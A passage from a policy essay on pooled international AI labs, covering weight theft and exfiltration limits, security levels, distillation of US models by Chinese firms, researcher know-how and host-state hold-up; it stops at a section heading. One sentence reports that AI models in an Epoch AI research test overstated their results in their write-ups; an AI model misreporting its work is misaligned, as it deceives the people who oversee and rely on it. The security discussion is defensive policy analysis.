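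A file of model weights doesn't include the training method. Its holder can see how the model is built, including the number and size of its layers, but not which data the developer used, in what order, or which experiments failed. When the developer finishes a better model, the holder has to copy that one too or learn to build its equivalent. A copy is also of little use without enough chips to run it.

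The gap between having a model and being able to build the next one may narrow as models learn to do AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force that works with frontier labs, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider a lab close to fully automated AI research the main case for the strongest protection. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If a model could do much of the work of designing its successor, anyone with a copy would have some of the developer's know-how in usable form.

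### How long copying takes

The time needed to send a model over a network depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits sent per second

A model's weights are numbers called parameters. The weights of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, takes about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

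One trillion parameters is a realistic model size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at that size, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. The table gives times for both sizes. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality, would halve those times.

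| Speed of the outgoing connection | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 259 days |

Even the longest of these times is short compared with the decade or so it took for learning to show in the Chinese car ventures, and that learning was only partial.

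The bottom row shows why developers limit outgoing data. Weights are far larger than the text a model produces. A connection of 1 megabit a second can carry about 125,000 characters of text a second, roughly a novel every five seconds, which is plenty for a research team. Sending out the weights would take the whole connection three months, giving defenders time to notice the traffic and stop it. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 and expects them eventually to make undetected copying very difficult, even for an attacker who has already broken into its other systems. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every other defence fails.

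This defence depends on the model being much larger than the traffic it has to send out, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. That is true of a model used only inside a lab, but less so of a commercial service. If a million customers each receive 200 characters a second, the service has to send 1.6 gigabits a second in total, and at that speed the one-terabyte file could be copied in less than an hour and a half. A company can still look for unusual traffic, but the size of the file no longer protects it much.

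Most proposals for pooled projects would spread data centres across several countries, which creates a further difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each protected group of machines in a single facility, with no direct network link to the others, and move anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. They admit that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the project would have to relax such rules or train each model in one country.

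### Protecting weights from a state

RAND's report also introduced a scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, that has since become common in the industry. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Systems at SL1 can resist amateurs, and those at SL3 criminal groups or some insiders. SL5 is for a developer that a leading state has made a priority target. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. The labs don't disclose their levels, so this was a personal estimate.

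Anthropic's account of its measures is consistent with that estimate. The company added more than 100 security controls in 2025, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks. An employee who needs the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic designed these measures to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It explicitly excluded states that target the company specifically and employees working for a state.

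Security was still a constraint in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 would have to withstand an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and with access that their state had built up over decades. The draft would cut the developer's network off completely from the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in smaller sealed areas that run only approved software. The chips would decrypt data only inside the processor, and the buildings would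 follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets.

Much of this doesn't exist yet. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and new ones take years to design, so the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. It also doubts that a private company can vet its employees thoroughly enough without government help.

State ownership could therefore improve security against outsiders. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important measure. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence with the labs and pay for protections that make no commercial sense. It discloses that some of its researchers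 work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but it is hard to dispute that these measures need governments. A government-owned project could draw on intelligence services and vetting powers from the start.

### Why co-owners are harder to guard against

These measures are much less effective against another parent. An outsider first has to get in, but a parent's engineers are already inside because the project exists to share the work. They know how the model runs and probably how its defences work. One parent may also own the building and employ the guards.

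Vetting is especially difficult in a pooled project. Security officers normally look for ties to a foreign government, but here a foreign government sent many of the staff and is also best placed to check their backgrounds. The SL5 draft includes American guidance that treats foreign ownership, control or influence as a risk when choosing suppliers, and the parents of a pooled project are all foreign to one another. Even an honest engineer may be subject to a law at home that compels cooperation with the intelligence services.

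Punishment is also weaker when a parent state orders the copying. A company can dismiss an employee who copies a model, and a prosecutor can bring charges, but a state's partners can only protest, retaliate or end the project. Because a parent has lasting access, it may be able to copy later models as well, whereas an outsider who succeeds once has a model that soon becomes outdated.

The two-person rule would work better if the two people who approve access had to come from different parents. No parent could then copy the weights without help from a rival's employee. Splitting the decryption keys among the members would apply the same idea to the whole project. But such rules protect only machines that the parents control together, because a parent that runs the model in its own data centre can change the rules there.

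How serious a copy would be depends on the agreement. In Goldstein and Salib's joint lab, both parents would have the model anyway, so a parent would breach the agreement by passing it to others or using it in a secret lab. MacAskill's plan divides the encrypted weights among the founding states, so a member that obtained a complete, usable copy would defeat one of the main safeguards against a takeover.

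### Learning from a model's answers

Guarding the weights file doesn't stop distillation, which requires only access to a model's outputs. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined it as prompting one model to produce outputs that can serve as training data for another. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions or tasks, keeps the best answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones.

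AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers who are short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and then use it repeatedly.

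Limits on outgoing data offer little protection here. If each of those examples took up 10,000 bytes, the set would total about 108 megabytes. A connection of 1 megabit a second could send it in 14 minutes, compared with 93 days for the hypothetical model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count outputs among the assets that need protection, and they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before those answers leave the secure area.

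Distillation can't reproduce everything the teacher model can do, according to Reuters, and the student's developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

American companies have reported large-scale distillation of their models. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using outputs to train competing models, but distillation itself is legal and common.

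On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot of drawing on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for its Kimi models. They also said the companies spread their requests across many accounts and platforms to avoid detection, and that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

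China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accuses the United States of double standards, because American companies have themselves reported distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. It also offers to discuss the matter in the planned AI dialogue.

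In July the ministry had already denied that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. These two claims are in tension. The ministry's claim that technology moves in both directions has better support. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models, though using a model that its owner has published is different from distilling one against its owner's terms.

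The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The numbers of accounts and exchanges can't settle this because they measure how much the companies took, not how much it improved their models. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the results.

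Distillation resembles the spillovers from joint ventures to Chinese manufacturers that had no stake in them. The companies named in the advisory needed no partnership with an American lab, so refusing to pool wouldn't end this kind of leakage. A pooled project might still make distillation easier, because a parent's staff would have legitimate reasons to use the model heavily and might see the intermediate reasoning that commercial services often hide. The parents would need an explicit rule on whether they may train their own models on the shared model's outputs, and a way to check that they follow it.

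### How quickly a copy loses value

A copied model keeps its capabilities but becomes less valuable as frontier models improve. Measurements of how far other developers lag behind the leaders roughly indicate how long the copy stays valuable.

In May, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that open-weight models released since January 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and put GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, 3.4 months behind. The lag was longer in later tests of specific skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was about seven months in September for visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities.

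According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These figures cover models that outsiders can test. A lab's unreleased models may be further ahead, and a partner inside a pooled project would have access to them.

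Suppose a developer is seven months behind the frontier and copies a model that its rival finished three months ago. The copy saves it four months. If it learns nothing from the copy, its own models will match the copy four months later. Knowledge of how to build an engine is slower to obtain but remains useful for much longer.

A short lead can still matter a great deal if the model is powerful enough. Its holder might use it to find weaknesses in a rival's computer systems before the rival repairs them, or to speed up research on the next model. An older model can also remain dangerous, because one that can help a criminal group make a weapon can still do so after a better model appears. The lag is a much better measure of a copy's competitive value than of the harm it could do.

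Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap was not closing steadily while the alleged distillation campaigns continued. Distillation may still have had a substantial effect, since the gap might have been wider without it, particularly as the United States was restricting chip exports. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking the practice.

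### Is leakage the purpose of a joint lab?

So far, copying by a partner has counted as a danger. Goldstein and Salib argue that between the United States and China it should be the aim. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model is non-rival, meaning that one party's use of it doesn't reduce what is left for others.
2. The leading power can therefore give the other a copy at almost no cost.
3. If both have equally good models, neither gains a decisive military advantage, so neither has to race or attack first.
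4. When researchers from both sides exchange ideas, the joint lab improves and both powers benefit.

The first step is correct, but it applies to cars as well as AI. Knowledge of how to build an engine is also non-rival, since Volkswagen's engineers still had it after SAIC's engineers learned it. Foreign carmakers still objected to leakage, because their partners could use the knowledge to compete for the same customers. A model is easy to share because copying it costs little, but its owner will want to share it only if a rival's gain doesn't hurt the owner much.

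The argument therefore depends on the third step. The trailing power would gladly accept a copy, but the leader would have to give up its lead. Goldstein and Salib argue that the risk of a preventive attack makes the lead itself dangerous, and that peace only requires "giving up a shot at ruling the world". A government that expects to win the race safely may consider that a lot to give up, but one that fears a war along the way should be glad to do it. Their case is strongest if both governments believe the race is more dangerous than parity.

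#### Leaks to outsiders

If a model leaks to another state or a criminal group, the two partners keep their copies but lose control over who else can use it. Sharing makes a leak more likely because the model is held in more places. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with two holders and 37% with nine. The 5% is only an illustration, and partners with better security than today's companies could have a lower risk.

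Both parents would have good reason to prevent a leak to criminals, so they should find it easier to cooperate on this than on leaks between themselves. But they may disagree about what counts as a leak. China's commerce ministry says it encourages open-source AI, and a Chinese parent might want to publish a model that its American partner considers too dangerous to release.

The joint lab also has to reconcile security with free exchange. Goldstein and Salib compare it to Silicon Valley house parties, where researchers from rival companies pick up each other's ideas. The strictest security plans divide staff into compartments and monitor them closely. A lab could protect its weights strictly and still let staff talk freely about methods, but those conversations would spread know-how beyond the lab.

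#### Unequal compute

One country can use the model weights without leaving less for another, but this isn't true of the chips that run them. So Goldstein and Salib want to split inference compute roughly equally. A country with 1/10,000 of its rival's compute could run only 1/10,000 as many copies of the same model.

The actual gap is smaller but still large. By Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China has 15%, so the United States could run about five times as many copies. If the two countries split all of this compute equally, each would have 45%, and the United States would have to hand over 40% of what it now controls. The weights are easy to share because copying them is free, but equal use of AI would require a costly transfer of chips, which is the opposite of current American policy.

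#### A better model kept secret

Anthropic shares Goldstein and Salib's worry about a better model kept secret. It writes in a position paper on open-weight models that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret for China's army alone. Beijing has the same reason to worry about a secret American model.

A joint lab with the best staff and the most money could stay ahead of a secret lab that started from nothing. But a parent's secret lab could start from the joint lab's weights and add private training in areas such as weapons design or cyberattacks. Making the two national versions would also give each side practice in adapting the shared model. The joint lab therefore guarantees both parents a minimum capability without ensuring that they are equal.

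Goldstein and Salib could reply that the private additions would be small, since both governments would put most of their money and talent into the joint lab, and that the lab's next model would soon overtake any privately improved version. Both governments could also make additions, which might roughly cancel out. But neither would know how much progress the other had made, and the joint lab is supposed to remove that uncertainty. The size of any secret lead would depend less on the weights, which both governments have, than on whether engineers returning from the joint lab knew enough to improve the model without the lab.

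## Know-how held by small research teams

A parent company that copies the weights gets the current model, but it needs know-how to build the next one. That know-how is closer than weights to what partners shared in a car venture, but in AI it comes in three forms that transfer differently: published ideas, secret methods that a lab could write down on a page, and judgement that people gain by running large experiments.

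### Published ideas, secret methods and judgement

Many of the ideas behind language models are public. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer, the design behind most of today's models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. A partner in a joint project would learn no more about the transformer than an outsider could learn from the paper, provided both have engineers who can understand it.

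A secret method can be just as short. Prime Intellect, an American AI company, tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. A well-tuned standard method takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600, or 21% fewer. The winning entries change the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's weights after each step, for example by limiting the size of each adjustment. Abecassis and colleagues projected a $2.8 billion training run for 2027, and a secret method that cut its cost by a fifth would save a lab $560 million. An engineer could probably memorize such a method and leave with it.

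Even knowing that a method exists has some value. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published how it was trained. OpenAI suspected that distillation had helped, but DeepSeek also benefited from knowing that the approach worked.

Judgement is harder to pass on. A team has to decide which small results deserve an expensive test, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may make its training collapse after a month. *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes some of the daily work at Meta. Researchers there trained their largest model on 992 chips for about two months, restarted it by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. When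 training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the model. Meta also published the team's logbook, which shows what they tried, but a reader would still need practice to recognise a different failure early.

| Form of know-how | How a partner gets it | What happens when a researcher leaves |
|---|---|---|
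| Published ideas | By reading the paper | Nobody loses or gains anything |
| Secret methods | By reading the code or hearing an explanation | The new employer may gain a copy, and the old lab keeps its own |
| Judgement | By working beside experienced people, probably through several large training runs | The new employer gains it, and the old lab loses it unless other staff have it too |

Only judgement is much like the factory skills in the Chinese car ventures. A secret method is more like a small set of model weights, because a partner can take all of it at once.

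### How many people have it

Frontier labs don't publish how many of their staff could plan a large training run from start to finish. Author lists give a rough upper limit, but they vary widely in length. DeepSeek's paper on R1 has about 200 authors, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000, many of whom probably worked on only one component each.

Companies' recruiting suggests that they consider the core group much smaller. In 2025, as Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting a team of about 50, Bloomberg reported. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. After several researchers left, OpenAI's research chief,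 Mark Chen, wrote to colleagues that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something".

Labs also regain know-how by rehiring people who left. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google in 2021 to start a company, and Google rehired him in 2024 as part of a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI to help found the rival lab Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI. More recently, the newsletter Turing Post described Google as losing key scientists while it moved DeepMind researchers to work on agents. The price of a deal like Shazeer's isn't a clean measure of know-how, because the buyer may also be paying to weaken a competitor or impress investors, but it does suggest that papers and code leave out something valuable.

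A count of the most-cited AI researchers gives little indication of where the secret methods are held. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the top 100 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, which seems to suggest that know-how is widely spread. Their sample was the 100 most-cited people who listed "machine learning" as a field on Google Scholar in October 2025. They counted everyone who worked outside the two countries or originally came from elsewhere, so the 87 would include a French researcher who had spent ten years at a Californian lab. Citations also measure published ideas, the one form of know-how that a lab can get without recruiting anyone. The figure is useful for its purpose in the paper, which is to estimate how many leading researchers the "bridge powers" might persuade to come home.

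How much the Chinese researchers would know on arrival matters more for a joint lab between the United States and China. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

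China can train strong researchers at home, and American labs employ many others who grew up there. DeepSeek's staff were already building models close to the frontier, so a partner like DeepSeek would start out far better able to absorb know-how than the first Chinese partners in car joint ventures were, and it should learn much faster.

### What courts and governments can restrict

Courts protect files better than they protect what people remember. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them to a personal account while working with two Chinese companies. An engineer who had memorized the main design choices would have left much less evidence than those uploads did.

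California law, which governs several of the leading labs, favours employees who change jobs. The state doesn't enforce most non-compete clauses, and its courts have rejected the argument that an employer may block a new job because the employee will inevitably use what they know. When xAI accused OpenAI of taking its secrets by hiring its staff, a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't allege misconduct by OpenAI itself. Britain is stricter on departing employees, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff there to non-compete terms of up to a year. Because a lead in AI often lasts months, a year's wait would make most secret methods much less valuable, but it would have less effect on the value of a researcher's judgement.

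Governments can go further by controlling where researchers travel and whom they work for. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China stopped two founders of the AI agent company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta, even though Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore.

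The United States restricts people as well, mostly through export controls. Since October 2022 its citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese facilities develop or make advanced chips, and some left their jobs in China as a result. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If such a rule covered training methods, an American engineer in a joint lab might need a licence to explain one to a Chinese colleague.

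China may soon have a similar power over AI methods. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

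The export-control exemption for published work roughly separates public ideas from secret methods. China's rules already treat technical cooperation with foreigners as a form of technology export, so a Chinese parent company could need Beijing's permission to bring a listed method into a joint lab abroad. The founding treaty could exempt the lab from both countries' controls. But each government would have to give up controls it has only recently started to apply to AI, and could threaten to reimpose them in a dispute.

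### Is a small team easier to wall off or easier to lose?

In the Chinese car industry, knowledge spread through thousands of workers and hundreds of parts suppliers, most of whom knew only a small part of how to make a car. A carmaker could lose one engineer without much harm, but it had no realistic way to stop knowledge from spreading.

A small research team is less likely to leak a secret than a large one. If, for illustration, each member had an independent 0.5% chance of passing on a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 22% with 50 people and over 99% with 1,000. A project can also check 50 people much more thoroughly than 1,000, pay them enough to stay, and notice if one of them starts copying files. These are good reasons for isolating the team where the danger comes from outsiders.

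One person can take a lot of valuable know-how out of a joint project. Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up by treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium, is a worrying precedent because it was a joint project of allied states with strict secrecy rules. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor and in 1974 helped translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers, and later led the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan still needed several years to make the machines work reliably, since the drawings didn't teach its engineers how to build and run centrifuges. But a researcher who left a pooled AI project with its secret methods might be useful to a capable rival within weeks.

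A small team is also easier to lose, even if nothing is stolen. If one parent supplied 25 of the team's 50 people, it could call them all home in a week. A government that controls its researchers' passports could make it very hard for them to refuse. When a foreign carmaker withdrew its managers from a venture, the factory, the tools and a trained workforce stayed behind. After such a recall, an AI lab would still have its weights, code and records, but it might have too few people who knew how to use them to build the next model.

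The project could give every important job to two people from different parents, so that neither government could remove the only expert. Each would then learn what the other knew, which is the leakage a cautious parent wants to prevent. Goldstein and Salib's lab could accept this because its purpose is to share. If the parents still want to protect their own methods, safeguards against losing people have the drawback of letting a partner take away more know-how.

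A small team seems easier to protect from outsiders but also easier for the project to lose, and losing it is probably a worse problem when the parents are states.

### Why a research project can't keep its core at home

Many companies avoid this problem in a joint venture by keeping their most valuable research in-house. They send the partner finished parts or designs and leave the remaining work to the venture. CFM International, the engine venture of General Electric and Snecma, took unusually strict precautions. The core of its engine, the hottest and most advanced part, came from a design for an American bomber, and in 1972 the US government refused to let General Electric export the technology. The government allowed the export the following year on condition that the core remained American. General Electric built the cores in the United States and shipped them to France, where Snecma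 stored them in a locked room that even its own president could not enter. Snecma made the fan and other parts around the core, and the partners sold tens of thousands of engines.

Urenco later used a similar arrangement in the United States. It supplied centrifuges to an enrichment plant in New Mexico as "black boxes", which the plant could use without access to the technology inside.

Both cases depended on a part that could be used without knowing how its maker had designed it. Snecma needed to know the core's shape, airflow and power output, and these changed little once the design was settled. It could improve its fan without learning how General Electric cooled the turbine blades.

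A trained model partly meets this condition. One parent could train a base model in-house and send the weights to the joint lab, which would adapt them to different languages or uses. But a partner can copy the weights, whereas Snecma couldn't make a second engine from a locked engine core. The lab would also need new weights for every generation of model. Its other parents would have paid for a frontier project but still couldn't build a frontier model, so they would in effect be customers with a long contract.

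If the lab trains the base model itself, its staff need the methods that members would hide by keeping a protected core. They choose the data, run small experiments and change the design when something fails, and secrecy about one of these decisions affects the others. A researcher who doesn't know why a colleague rejected an approach may spend a month testing it again. The lab that Goldstein and Salib propose would merge the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of the two companies, which leaves no room for a protected core. MacAskill's plan goes further in one respect, because members would stop training their own frontier models and so would have no comparable lab at home in which to keep the core.

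Some work can still be divided. Abecassis and colleagues propose letting members take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner, and share the first and most expensive stage of training while each builds its own applications on top. They note that frontier labs rely on trade secrets more than patents, so the agreement would have to protect both the secrets members bring and the ones they discover together. A parent could reasonably keep its work on applications secret, but secrecy harms the other members more the closer the work is to the shared training run.

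A parent can also hold back secretly, for example by sending good researchers but not its best, or by asking them not to mention a particular method. Snecma would have noticed a missing core on the first day, but researchers in a lab don't notice when a colleague withholds a suggestion. The other parents might suspect something only if the first parent's own models improved faster than the joint ones. Goldstein and Salib expect high pay, excellent colleagues and plentiful compute to attract the best people from both countries. That might persuade the researchers, but their governments would also have to let them join.

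### Could AI turn know-how into something copyable?

All of this assumes that people hold the important knowledge. The more research AI can do by itself, the more of that knowledge a copy of the weights contains. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a disagreement over how to interpret researchers' present use of AI. Some observers see the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see more ordinary tools in workflows that people still run.

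AI already does much of the practical work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by September it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities, judge results and decide which ideas to pursue. Later OpenAI figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), show rapid change. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

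In the same figures, agents' success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Monitoring a run was one of the skills that Meta's team had to learn through dozens of restarts, so at least part of what looked like judgement a few years ago is now encoded in a model's weights.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave a more cautious account, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, as reported in The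 News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kavukcuoglu's term covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which can matter a great deal even while people still direct most changes.

Experiments suggest the same division of labour. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI, gave people eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two models. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The figure comes from one small task with a clear measure of success, so it can't be generalised to all research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are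 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, adds that models' AI research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

Models have done worse when they had to find the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was a training technique that lets a model teach itself from its mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results, so a lab would have needed capable people to notice the failure.

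Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test, but their training had already covered the human method, so their results are poor evidence of invention. They do illustrate how know-how becomes copyable. Once researchers publish a method, the next generation of models can learn it in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights then has it too. A lab that trained a model on its own code and internal reports could put its secret methods into the weights in the same way.

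Agents also struggled with judgement in another experiment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that two agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and continued in unpromising directions. Much of an experienced researcher's value comes from knowing when to abandon such directions.

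Agents, however, leave far better records than people. A human team may remember a failed experiment without writing it down, whereas an agent's instructions, attempts and results are already text and code. Prime Intellect published its agents' notes, a record of every run, and the reasoning of the open-weight models. In a pooled project, a parent that copied such records could have its own agents search them in minutes, and would learn which approaches had failed as well as which had worked. The project therefore has to protect its agents' logs almost as carefully as its weights, although the logs are harder to protect because they are much smaller and far more of the staff need to read them.

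For now, automation makes secret methods and routine skills easier to copy, but people still choose the direction of research. That could make the experts who make those choices more valuable, because one person with good judgement can direct many AI agents and a wrong decision wastes more compute. A parent company that left the project with the model weights and the logs would have most of what it needed to continue. It might lack only a few dozen people, whom the other parents would also be trying to keep.

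## Computing power that a host state can seize or switch off

Running the weights and doing research both require chips, which sit in a data centre on some state's territory. That host state controls the police, the courts and usually the power supply there. In a dispute, the other partners can recall their staff and may keep a copy of the weights, but they can't move the data centre. Companies that build factories abroad face the same risk.

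### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

Hold-up means using a partner's sunk investment to demand better terms. Suppose a carmaker can spend $1 billion on a foreign plant that will earn $1.2 billion over its life, or $300 million if the carmaker closes it and sells the tools. Before building, the carmaker would reject any deal that let the host take more than $200 million of the earnings. After building, it would stay unless the host took more than $900 million. The extra $700 million is the part of the investment that the carmaker can't recover by leaving, and the host can bargain for all of it.

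The economist Raymond Vernon described how this happens between companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and his model became known as the "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the first deal favours the foreign company. Bargaining power then moves to the host government as the company's assets become hostages, and the government imposes more conditions. Vernon was thinking of mines and oil fields, and governments nationalised oil companies' holdings in the 1970s, soon after his prediction.

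Factories fit the model less well. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of American manufacturers' subsidiaries in developing countries found little sign that their position weakened with time in the same way. Unlike a mine, which contains everything of value on the first day, a factory needs new designs and parts from its foreign parent every few years, and the parent can withhold them.

Home governments can also protect a company. Ravi Ramamurti argued in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'* (2001) that host governments increasingly bargain first with the investors' home governments, over trade and investment rules that limit what hosts can later demand from a company. In a pooled project the investors are states, so a host that seized their machines could expect them to retaliate well beyond the project.

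### A captured factory and a captured data centre

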